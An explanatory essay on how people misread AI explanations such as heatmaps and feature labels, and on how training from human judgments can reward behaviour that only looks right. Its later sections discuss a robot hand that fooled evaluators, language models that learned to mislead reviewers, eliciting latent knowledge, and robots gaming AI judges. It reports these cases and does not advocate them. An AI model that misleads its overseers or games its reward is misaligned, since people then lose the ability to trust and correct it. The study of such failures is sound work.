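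Suppose that 90% of heatmaps from a sound model fall on the affected side of the chest, as do 80% from a model that detects drains. A heatmap on the affected side then favours the sound model by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. A heatmap centred on a printed marker in the corner of the X-ray would be much stronger evidence against the model, because a sound model would rarely produce one.

Heatmaps are more useful for finding certain faults than for confirming that a model is sound. The review *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes researchers using saliency maps, among other methods, to examine models that detect COVID-19 from chest images. It also describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from whether a priest had visited the patient. The words "priest's visit" make that problem easy to recognize. A heatmap, by contrast, marks a location without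 naming what the model responded to there, so the reader has to guess.

### The same picture from a network that knows nothing

A trained network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that determine how it processes an image. If a saliency map explains the model, it should change when someone replaces those weights with random numbers. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tested several saliency methods this way, randomising the weights of a network trained on photographs in 17 stages, starting from the output end.

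| Method | What it does | What happened to the map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures the score's sensitivity to each pixel | It changed |
| Grad-CAM | Combines weighted feature maps | It changed |
| Guided backpropagation | Calculates the gradient but discards negative values at each step back through the network | It hardly changed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps | It hardly changed |
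| Integrated gradients, and gradient × input | Multiply a gradient by the pixel's brightness | Positive and negative values were scrambled, but the object's outline remained |

The researchers concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM passed, while guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. If a method gives nearly the same picture for a trained network and a random one, the picture's likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the picture, like the dark lamp at Three Mile Island, gives almost no evidence about what the reader wants to know.

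In a second test, researchers shuffled the labels on the training images and trained new models on them. These models memorised more than 95% of the false labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of a handwritten digit, although the model had learned nothing general about digits.

The failing maps looked convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Someone looking at a photograph of a bird expects the bird to matter, so an outline of the bird looks like a good explanation. Integrated gradients can mislead in a similar way because the method multiplies gradients by pixel brightness. A black background becomes zero whatever the gradients are, so a pale object stands out even if the network has random weights.

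Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the summary suggests. On one measure of image similarity, its maps stayed about as similar as those of the methods that failed. Passing is also weak evidence that a map is accurate, because a map can depend on a model's weights and still misrepresent them.

Critics replied that the test's outcome depends on the images as well as the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that each contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined each model's answer, and its maps differed from those of a random network, so it passed this version of the test. The original test may have been unfair to guided backpropagation, because when a picture contains only one prominent object, a map from almost any network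 is likely to outline that object.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified respond to randomising the weights, which fits the 2018 results. It also noted that the outcome can depend on how researchers randomise them, although Adebayo and colleagues got the same results with two kinds of random numbers.

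The critics showed that guided backpropagation can carry some information about a model, but a doctor looking at one map of one X-ray still can't tell whether the highlighted outline came from the model or from the image.

Researchers have since come to use the test routinely. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended it to models that locate several objects in a picture. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new type of classifier and found that the maps changed greatly after randomisation. The paper treats this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but the test cannot establish that.

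### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

A method that passes every randomisation test could still fail to help the person reading the heatmap. In an experiment published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether heatmaps help clinicians. They gave clinicians advice from models they had deliberately trained to be biased, and showed half of the clinicians heatmaps that should have exposed the bias.

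According to The Hospitalist, the participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see heatmaps with the AI's predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. Each clinician read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and assessed whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The first two cases had no AI advice, the next six did, and the last came with advice from an imaginary colleague.

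One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith explain that the heatmaps for such models highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density.

Without AI advice, the clinicians were right in about 73% of their assessments. The table shows the change from that level in percentage points.

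| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With a biased model, the heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, according to Healthcare Dive, and this difference was not statistically significant. (The small mismatch with the table is probably due to rounding.) The heatmaps may still have helped modestly, but accuracy was also slightly higher with them when the model was sound. If they had helped people notice bias, they should have raised accuracy much more with the biased model than with the sound one.

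This is only indirect evidence of whether clinicians noticed that the advice was worthless, because the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy. But clinicians who noticed could have ignored the advice and scored about 73%, as they had without AI. The biased predictions lowered accuracy mostly by reducing specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients did not have.

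Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team thought the heatmaps were obvious and expected people to see that the model was behaving incorrectly. They were obvious to someone who already suspected a fault. A clinician had to notice that the colour lay over bone, realise that the model had based its prediction on that area, and conclude that the prediction was unreliable. Nearly 67% of participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased. Some of them may have assumed the model had detected something in the bone that they could not see.

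The language people use for heatmaps may encourage this. Malcom and Smith describe one as a picture of "where the AI model was looking". When a radiologist looks at a patch of lung, colleagues can usually assume that the radiologist is checking it for disease, but a classifier's score can depend on a patch for reasons unrelated to disease.

The experiment was an online survey of participants who were younger than average, and reading a written case differs from treating a patient. The researchers also suggested that training or explanations in words might work better.

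### Data scientists and the spike at age 38

The clinicians had little experience with how AI models work, but people who build models also misread explanations of them. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use plots that show how much each input contributed to a model's predictions. Six used plots of a GAM, a model simple enough to display directly, and five used SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs of a more complex model.

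The model used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers planted faults in the data. For one of these, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values. The model then predicted high incomes for people aged exactly 38, and the plots showed a spike at that age.

Only four of the 11 expressed doubt about it. Another participant said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, the data scientists found 2.5 of six problems but rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

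The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw plots with the names of the inputs rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they did not rate it as significantly less ready for use. Few people in either group voiced suspicions about the data, the model or the tools. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model favourably for deployment.

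Only 5.6% of participants accurately described what the score axis meant for plots of single predictions, and 1.9% did so for the other two types. Around half got it wrong altogether, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions. Answers that only repeated the axis title did not count as accurate, although the people who gave them may have understood more than they wrote.

People who read the plots more accurately or had more machine learning experience gave lower deployment ratings. More experienced people were also less confident that the explanations were reasonable, but this correlation was weak (−0.17). One person with two months' experience worried about the spike, while another with four years' experience saw no warning signs in the rearranged plots.

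Kaur and colleagues studied tables of data, so their results do not apply directly to medical images. But a coloured patch on an X-ray gives the reader less to question than their plots did. The plots named each input, and the strange value was an ordinary age that anyone could question.

### When an explanation makes checking cheap

An explanation can help people reject bad advice if it makes the advice easy to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time.

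Some participants saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, highlighting the route made no difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions, because they could easily solve the maze without it. It made no clear difference at 25 by 25 either. At 50 by 50, where the maze was hard to solve but the coloured line was easy to follow, people who saw the highlighted route accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

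People accepted more wrong suggestions when the researchers gave the same route in words, such as "left, up, right, up", instead of highlighting it. Written routes were no better than no explanation. In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this accepted none of the wrong suggestions. Each saw only about three wrong suggestions, so a true acceptance rate of a few per cent could easily have produced the same result.

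A bonus of 50 cents per correct answer also reduced over-reliance compared with a bonus of one cent. People evidently weighed the effort of checking against what they could gain, much as Moray and Inagaki argued a sensible operator would.

These results are compatible with Jabbour's. The researchers designed the explanations in the maze so that a route through a wall proved the suggestion wrong. A heatmap gives no such proof, because a model can be right about pneumonia when its heatmap covers an odd place and wrong when the heatmap covers the lung. The clinician still has to interpret the X-ray and the other evidence to check the prediction, and the heatmap saves little of that work.

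The maze experiments therefore suggest testing any explanation by whether a reader can use it to detect a wrong answer with much less effort than working out the answer alone. Few real decisions are as easy to verify as a route through a maze, but some come close, such as whether to accept a claim that cites a sentence in a document.

### Labels for a model's internal features

Newer tools are meant to name what a model responds to, instead of only showing where it is. They use activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input. One such tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that rewrites those numbers as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person would recognise.

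Labelling a classifier's internal features could reveal when it relies on a chest drain instead of signs of a collapsed lung. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* describes a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features, trained on the internal activations of a chest X-ray model. The researchers kept the 120 features that best separated images with a collapsed lung from those without, then asked a language model to score how likely each was to be a misleading shortcut. A feature labelled "drainage tube" would identify what the model detected, provided that the label is right, whereas a heatmap shows only which part of the image mattered.

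When there are thousands of features, people usually have a language model label them. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes the standard procedure for text. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active, writes a short description of the feature, and uses that description to predict how active the feature will be in other passages. The feature's interpretability score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activity.

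Many of the resulting labels, including the one in the paper's title, do not match how their features behave. For example, suppose a feature is strongly active in 50 passages about coffee and weakly active in 500 about other things. If the language model's input contains mainly the strong cases, "coffee" will seem a good label. But someone who concludes that a text is about coffee because the feature is active will be wrong ten times out of eleven.

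An inactive feature can mislead too. *DECODE* (2026) discusses feature absorption, in which a feature seems to track a concept but fails to activate in some arbitrary cases, where another feature activates instead. Checking one feature at a time does not reveal the problem. Anyone who used such a feature as an alarm might assume that the concept was absent when the feature was inactive, and so make an omission error.

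Researchers have also repeated the 2018 randomisation test on these tools, with similar results. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights. In many settings, the labels scored about as well as those for trained models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained language model but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

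Text has so much structure that even a random feature may respond to something a person can name. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the feature reflects anything the model has learned, though some labels may still be correct. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends treating a label as a hypothesis and testing it on difficult near-misses. It adds that a feature might predict the sentiment of a text without playing any part in the model's own decision about sentiment. Readers of heatmaps make a similar leap when they conclude that the model found the disease in a region because that region affected the score.

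Another new tool, the natural language autoencoder, describes activations in full sentences. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains that one language model turns an activation into text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Researchers have applied the tool to three of Anthropic's Claude models. The descriptions are informative, but some contain false claims about what the model was reading, and further training does not reduce the rate of these errors.

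*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the training goal itself allows a false description to score perfectly. Suppose the first model always described activations about tax as "a letter about sailing", and used that phrase for nothing else. The second model could learn to rebuild the right activation from the phrase every time, even though the phrase would tell a human reader something false.

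*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes reconstructing the source text from the activation and having a separate model answer questions about it. This method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the general meaning than the best alternative, and up to 9.3 points more of the detail. A person can also inspect the reconstructed text, which makes some errors easier to catch.

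There is much less evidence about how people read the labels than about whether the labels are accurate. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people tried to name what two features of an image model responded to, such as bare branches or water, from five example images each. The researchers removed responses in which both answers were missing or very vague. This makes sense for measuring how good the remaining descriptions were, but it leaves out people who could not read the display.

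*Neural Transparency* (2025) showed users a visualisation of a chatbot's internal activity. Afterwards, they trusted the system more but were no more confident that they could predict its behaviour. The paper presents this as reassuring because the display did not make people overconfident, but the display could equally have increased trust without improving understanding. To find out, researchers would have to do what Jabbour did with biased models and give some people a wrong label to see whether they notice.

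## A robot hand that only appeared to grasp: people judging AI from camera images

When developers train an AI system on people's judgments, a misreading can change how the system behaves, whereas a person who misreads a heatmap may trust a model too much but doesn't change it.

In 2017, researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind were training a simulated robot hand to grasp objects, and people judged its attempts from video clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how the hand fooled these people by ending up between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping the object. The picture was accurate, but a flat image contains little information about depth, so a hand in front of an object can look much like a hand around it.

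### From people's choices to a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical score, called the reward. Someone normally has to write a formula for the reward, which is difficult for a task such as scrambling an egg. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the formula with people's choices, in a loop:

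1. The policy, which is the program that chooses the robot's movements, makes many attempts at the task.
2. Software cuts clips of one or two seconds from these attempts and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or marks them as impossible to compare.
3. A second program, the reward predictor, adjusts its scores to fit the choices people have made so far.
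4. The policy trains to earn higher predicted scores, and its new attempts supply the next clips.

A person usually needed three to five seconds to judge each pair. OpenAI taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 of these judgments, which took less than an hour, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of experience. The reward predictor therefore scored nearly everything the robot did, and it applied each human judgment to all the attempts that looked similar.

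The predictor assumes that people choose between clips A and B with this probability:

chance of choosing A = e^A ÷ (e^A + e^B)

Here A and B are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. Suppose people prefer a false grasp to an obvious failure in 80% of comparisons. The predictor fits those choices best if it scores the false grasp higher than the failure by ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or about 1.39.

### Why training repeats the mistake

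In the training loop, each approval of a false grasp raises the predicted reward for similar images. The policy then produces more of them, which gives people more chances to make the same mistake. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the operators' misreading of the valve lamp did not make valves more likely to stick. The training loop can reinforce false grasps even if the policy does not represent cameras or people. The hand only has to land in front of the object by accident a few times and score better there than when it visibly fails.

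Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. This is reasonable for slips of attention, which favour either clip equally often. But an image that looks like a grasp leads nearly everyone to the same answer, so collecting more judgments only increases the predictor's confidence. The allowance even makes the problem slightly worse, because if a tenth of the answers are random, an 80% preference in the data implies a stronger real preference, and the gap in the example grows from 1.39 to about 1.61.

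When choosing clips for people to compare, the software favoured pairs on which several reward predictors disagreed, so if the predictors all scored the false grasp highly, people would be less likely to review it. People could mark a pair as impossible to compare, but someone who thought they had seen a grasp would have no reason to, and the method discarded the marked pairs anyway.

Asking people for feedback throughout training corrects some errors. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, one policy for the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Someone shown those rallies later in training could have marked them down. More feedback probably wouldn't correct the false grasp, because it would still look real to the people judging it.

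### What the evaluator sees and believes

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what this kind of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), produces under partial observability. This is the condition of a judge who sees only some of what determines whether an outcome is good. Their model separates the steps between the event and the rating:

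- The attempt has a true state, such as a hand holding an object, and a true value.
- The evaluator sees an observation, such as a clip, which may look the same for several different states.
- The evaluator forms a belief, which gives each possible state a probability.
- The rating is the average value of those states, weighted by the probabilities.

Lang and colleagues proved that ordinary RLHF, with unlimited comparisons, favours the policy with the highest average rating. That policy might also have the highest average true value, but nothing in the training ensures it.

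The proof assumes that a given state always produces the same observation, and that evaluators choose between clips by applying the formula above to the value they expect from each clip. Real people don't calculate expected values or assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events. Lang and colleagues call their assumption about evaluators optimistic and expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad.

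### Two ways to produce the same image

In an invented example, a successful grasp is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. Evaluators believe that 80% of images that look like a grasp show a real one, so they rate each of these images 0.8. An honest attempt succeeds half the time and fails visibly the other half, so its average rating is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. Putting the hand between the camera and the object never succeeds, but it looks like a grasp every time, so its average rating is 0.8.

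| | Honest attempt | Hand in front of the object |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average rating with one camera | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Average overestimate with one camera | 0 | 0.8 |
| Average underestimate with one camera | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average rating with a second camera | 0.5 | 0 |

The evaluators' belief could be reasonable when training begins. Suppose that 80 of the robot's first 90 attempts are genuine attempts to grasp the object and produce 40 real grasps, while in the other ten the hand only stops in front of it. Of the 50 grasp-like images, 40 are real, which is exactly 80%. Training then reinforces the false grasps. By the time they make up half of all attempts, only a third of the grasp-like images are real, and eventually none are. The evaluators go wrong because they don't update their belief as this share falls.

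Making evaluators more suspicious of all grasp-like images wouldn't fix the ranking. If they trusted such images only 20% of the time, the honest attempt would score 0.1 and the false grasp would still score twice as much, 0.2, because it produces the image twice as often. Lang and colleagues found that the gap between ratings and true values disappears if evaluators know exactly what the policy does and reason perfectly, but people who knew that would have little need for the video.

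### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with the best one possible. A policy shows deceptive inflation if evaluators overestimate it more than they overestimate the best policy and rate it higher. It shows overjustification if evaluators underestimate it less than they underestimate the best policy, but its true value is lower. If RLHF selects a policy that is not truly the best, and would not have selected the best one, the policy it selects must show at least one of these failures.

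The false grasp is a clear case of deceptive inflation. "Deceptive" here means that the behavior misleads evaluators and is rewarded for doing so, and does not imply intent. The false grasp also technically meets the definition of overjustification, since evaluators never underestimate it and its true value is lower, but the term is not meant to cover such cases.

For a more typical case of overjustification, suppose the robot can turn and hold each object up to the camera after grasping it. Evaluators are then certain of every success, but the robot drops some objects while turning, so its success rate falls from 50% to 45%. Its rating still rises from 0.4 to 0.45, so training favours showing objects to the camera even though this makes the robot worse at the task. Lang and colleagues compare this to a student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time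 to plan what to do next.

Whether such a display is a waste depends on how useful the information is, which the definition leaves out because it includes only the immediate loss. If evaluators would otherwise reward the false grasp, knowing which grasps are real is worth dropping a few objects.

### A second camera

A side camera would show the gap between the hand and the object. Evaluators in the example could then rate every real grasp 1 and every false one 0, which would reverse the ranking. OpenAI got a similar result with one camera by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

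A weaker check may not be enough. If evaluators kept the single camera but learned to spot some of the false grasps, the average rating for a false grasp would be 0.8 times the share they missed. That is higher than the honest attempt's 0.4 unless they catch at least half.

Developers now often use AI models instead of people to judge the clips, and those models also have trouble when something blocks the view. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) tested several on 180 recordings of real robots, split equally among successes, partial successes and failures. Two existing reward models that used a single view were right less than 40% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. The paper attributes this mainly to losing track of hidden objects and recommends combining several views. However, large general-purpose models such as GPT-5 reached about 83%, so the number of cameras was not the only factor.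 These larger models typically erred by counting a near miss as a success.

A judge could also report that it can't tell. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) describes a reward model that estimates its own confidence, because its predictions get worse when part of the scene is hidden. That would help when the view is obviously blocked, but less with the 2017 hand, which was misleading because the image seemed clear.

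### Working out what the evaluator meant

Another possible remedy is to keep the evaluator's rating but interpret it differently. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) uses the robot hand as an example. If developers know the evaluator believed the hand was holding the ball, they can treat the approval as evidence that people value holding the ball, and reward the hand for actually doing so.

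This requires a good model of what evaluators believe, and even a perfect model can leave their values undetermined. Suppose an evaluator believes a grasp-like image has an 80% chance of showing a real grasp, and rates the image 0.8. The evaluator might value a real grasp at 1 and a false one at 0, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, or a real grasp at 0.75 and a false one at 1, since 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. As long as real and false grasps always look the same, comparing images can't show which values the evaluator holds. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. In four small simulated tests, accounting for the evaluator's beliefs led to the best policy three times, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

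Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to estimate people's beliefs, but their paper is theoretical and they have not tested this. Asking people would be simpler. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people who compare clips also record the reasons for their choice. The reasons are meant to train a better reward model, but someone could also check a reason such as "it picked up the ball" against the simulator.

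Evaluators could also wait to see what happens next. *RLHS* (2025) proposes basing feedback on simulated consequences. It addresses people's failure to predict how an AI's advice will turn out for them later, which is a different problem from the one Lang and colleagues address. The idea would also suit the robot hand, because a hand that isn't holding anything will come up empty when it lifts.

### The diamond in the vault

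A few white lines fixed the problem in the 2017 experiment. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, asked whether such fixes would still work with a much more capable system. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI considers many plans, predicts what the camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video people would approve. Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge only the video. Some plans would keep the diamond safe, while others would only make the camera show a safe diamond.

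Christiano and colleagues agree that it is sensible to install more cameras and other independent sensors, but they give two reasons for not relying on this. It may stop working as systems carry out more sophisticated plans, and nobody can know in advance when that will happen. They also think it is dangerous for people to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

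The number of sensors matters less than whether any bad outcome still looks good on all of them. Each new camera rules out some of those outcomes, and with a simple hand and two well-placed cameras, there may be none left that training could find by accident. A system that searches through a huge number of plans is more likely to find such an outcome if one exists, and it selects plans by how they look on the sensors. On flight 447, comparing three speed sensors helped little because ice affected them all in the same way. In the vault, the search itself could produce a plan that makes all the sensors misleading at once.

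Christiano and colleagues would prefer to ask the AI. To predict the video correctly, its prediction model must in some sense contain the information that the camera no longer shows the room. They consider training a "reporter", an added part of the model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People would train it on easy cases where they are sure of the answer, but two kinds of reporter would fit that training equally well:

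| | What it reports | Easy cases | Cases that fool people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | What the model's own information implies | Right | Right |
| Human simulator | What a person watching the video would believe | Right | Wrong |

If people make mistakes in the easy cases, the human simulator fits the training better because it copies those mistakes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves formal versions of this argument. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that scores perfectly on the evaluator's ratings will report what the evaluator would believe. If the evaluator is perfect in training but would make mistakes elsewhere, training may still produce such an AI, and feedback on behaviour alone can't rule it out.

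The second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that an honest AI is not guaranteed, but not how likely one is. It also applies only to training that selects AIs purely by performance. Real training methods are more likely to produce some equally good performers than others, though nobody has shown that the honest ones are more likely. Developers might also use more than behaviour to judge an AI. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the Alignment Research Center proposes using the reasons behind a model's prediction to distinguish a diamond that stays from one that only appears to stay. That requires reading the model's internals, and people have already misread heatmaps meant to help with that.

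### Evaluators with three minutes to read

The vault is a thought experiment, but researchers have looked for the same effect in text. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 people three minutes per answer to judge a language model's answers to questions about long passages, and gave ten students ten minutes per program to judge computer programs. Both groups judged outputs from before and after the model's training, without knowing which was which.

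| Task and source of the reward | Judgments that were wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their outputs more often. Each question had two possible answers, and after one kind of training the evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on questions and slightly more time than before on programs, so they had not become lazier.

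Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what caused this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the reward model for the question-answering task never received the passage, so it could only score how convincing an argument sounded. The language model received so little of the passage that in 86–88% of cases it could not have worked out the answer. When they supplied the full text and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw rewards rise while accuracy fell.

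This is a strong objection to treating the figures as typical of RLHF. It is less clear which change made the difference. When Chandna and colleagues went back to the shortened texts but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern did not return. So the missing text can't be the whole explanation. They also tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study.

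They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in real products trained on users' reactions. Their result fits Lang and colleagues' theory quite well. A reward model without the passage is an extreme case of partial observability, and giving it the passage is like adding the second camera.

### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

AI judges can also misread events that are in plain view. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a robot that held a toy monkey above a towel without clearly putting it down. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google robotics model, gave this attempt 5 out of 5. It gave only 2 out of 5 to a robot that successfully opened a drawer.

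Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, measured what happens when a robot trains on such scores. The task was to open the middle one of several drawers, and an AI judge called Robometer scored each attempt from eight video frames. In simulation, training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. They then ran the trained policies on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each row of this table:

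| Reward used in training | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer's scores | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| The simulator's record of the task | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer's scores on corrected images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Chance does not easily explain the gap between 24.2% and 10.0%, though the true difference could be anywhere from about 4 to 25 points.

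A developer could easily miss this problem, because the success rate was rising and the judge seemed accurate. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. But most failures were attempts that achieved almost nothing, which are easy to score low. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time.

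A failure doesn't have to score higher than success for training to encourage it. It only has to score higher than the attempts it replaces. In an idealised form of this training, each outcome changes according to this rule:

new share ∝ old share × e^(score ÷ β)

A larger constant β keeps the policy closer to its starting point during training. The simulated robot began with 17% successes, 14% wrong drawers and 69% other failures. Suppose the scores double the weight of both successes and wrong drawers. The weights become 34, 28 and 69, and dividing each by their total of 131 gives about 26%, 21% and 53%. Successes and wrong drawers both become more common, while other failures become less common.

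Developers can use the rule to look for failures before training. Luo and colleagues used it to predict which of three block arrangements would lead a robot to stack the wrong block. Training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they picked, and did not raise it in the other two. Developers need to know which kind of failure to look for, though, and they can't score a failure that the starting policy never produces.

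They also found a fix, which was to redraw the video frames with every object the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, then have Robometer score those frames. An attempt that opened the wrong drawer now looked like one that had opened nothing. This worked well because the training took place in a simulator, where software can redraw a scene exactly. It would not have helped with the 2017 hand, which had moved no other object and so would have looked the same in the redrawn image.
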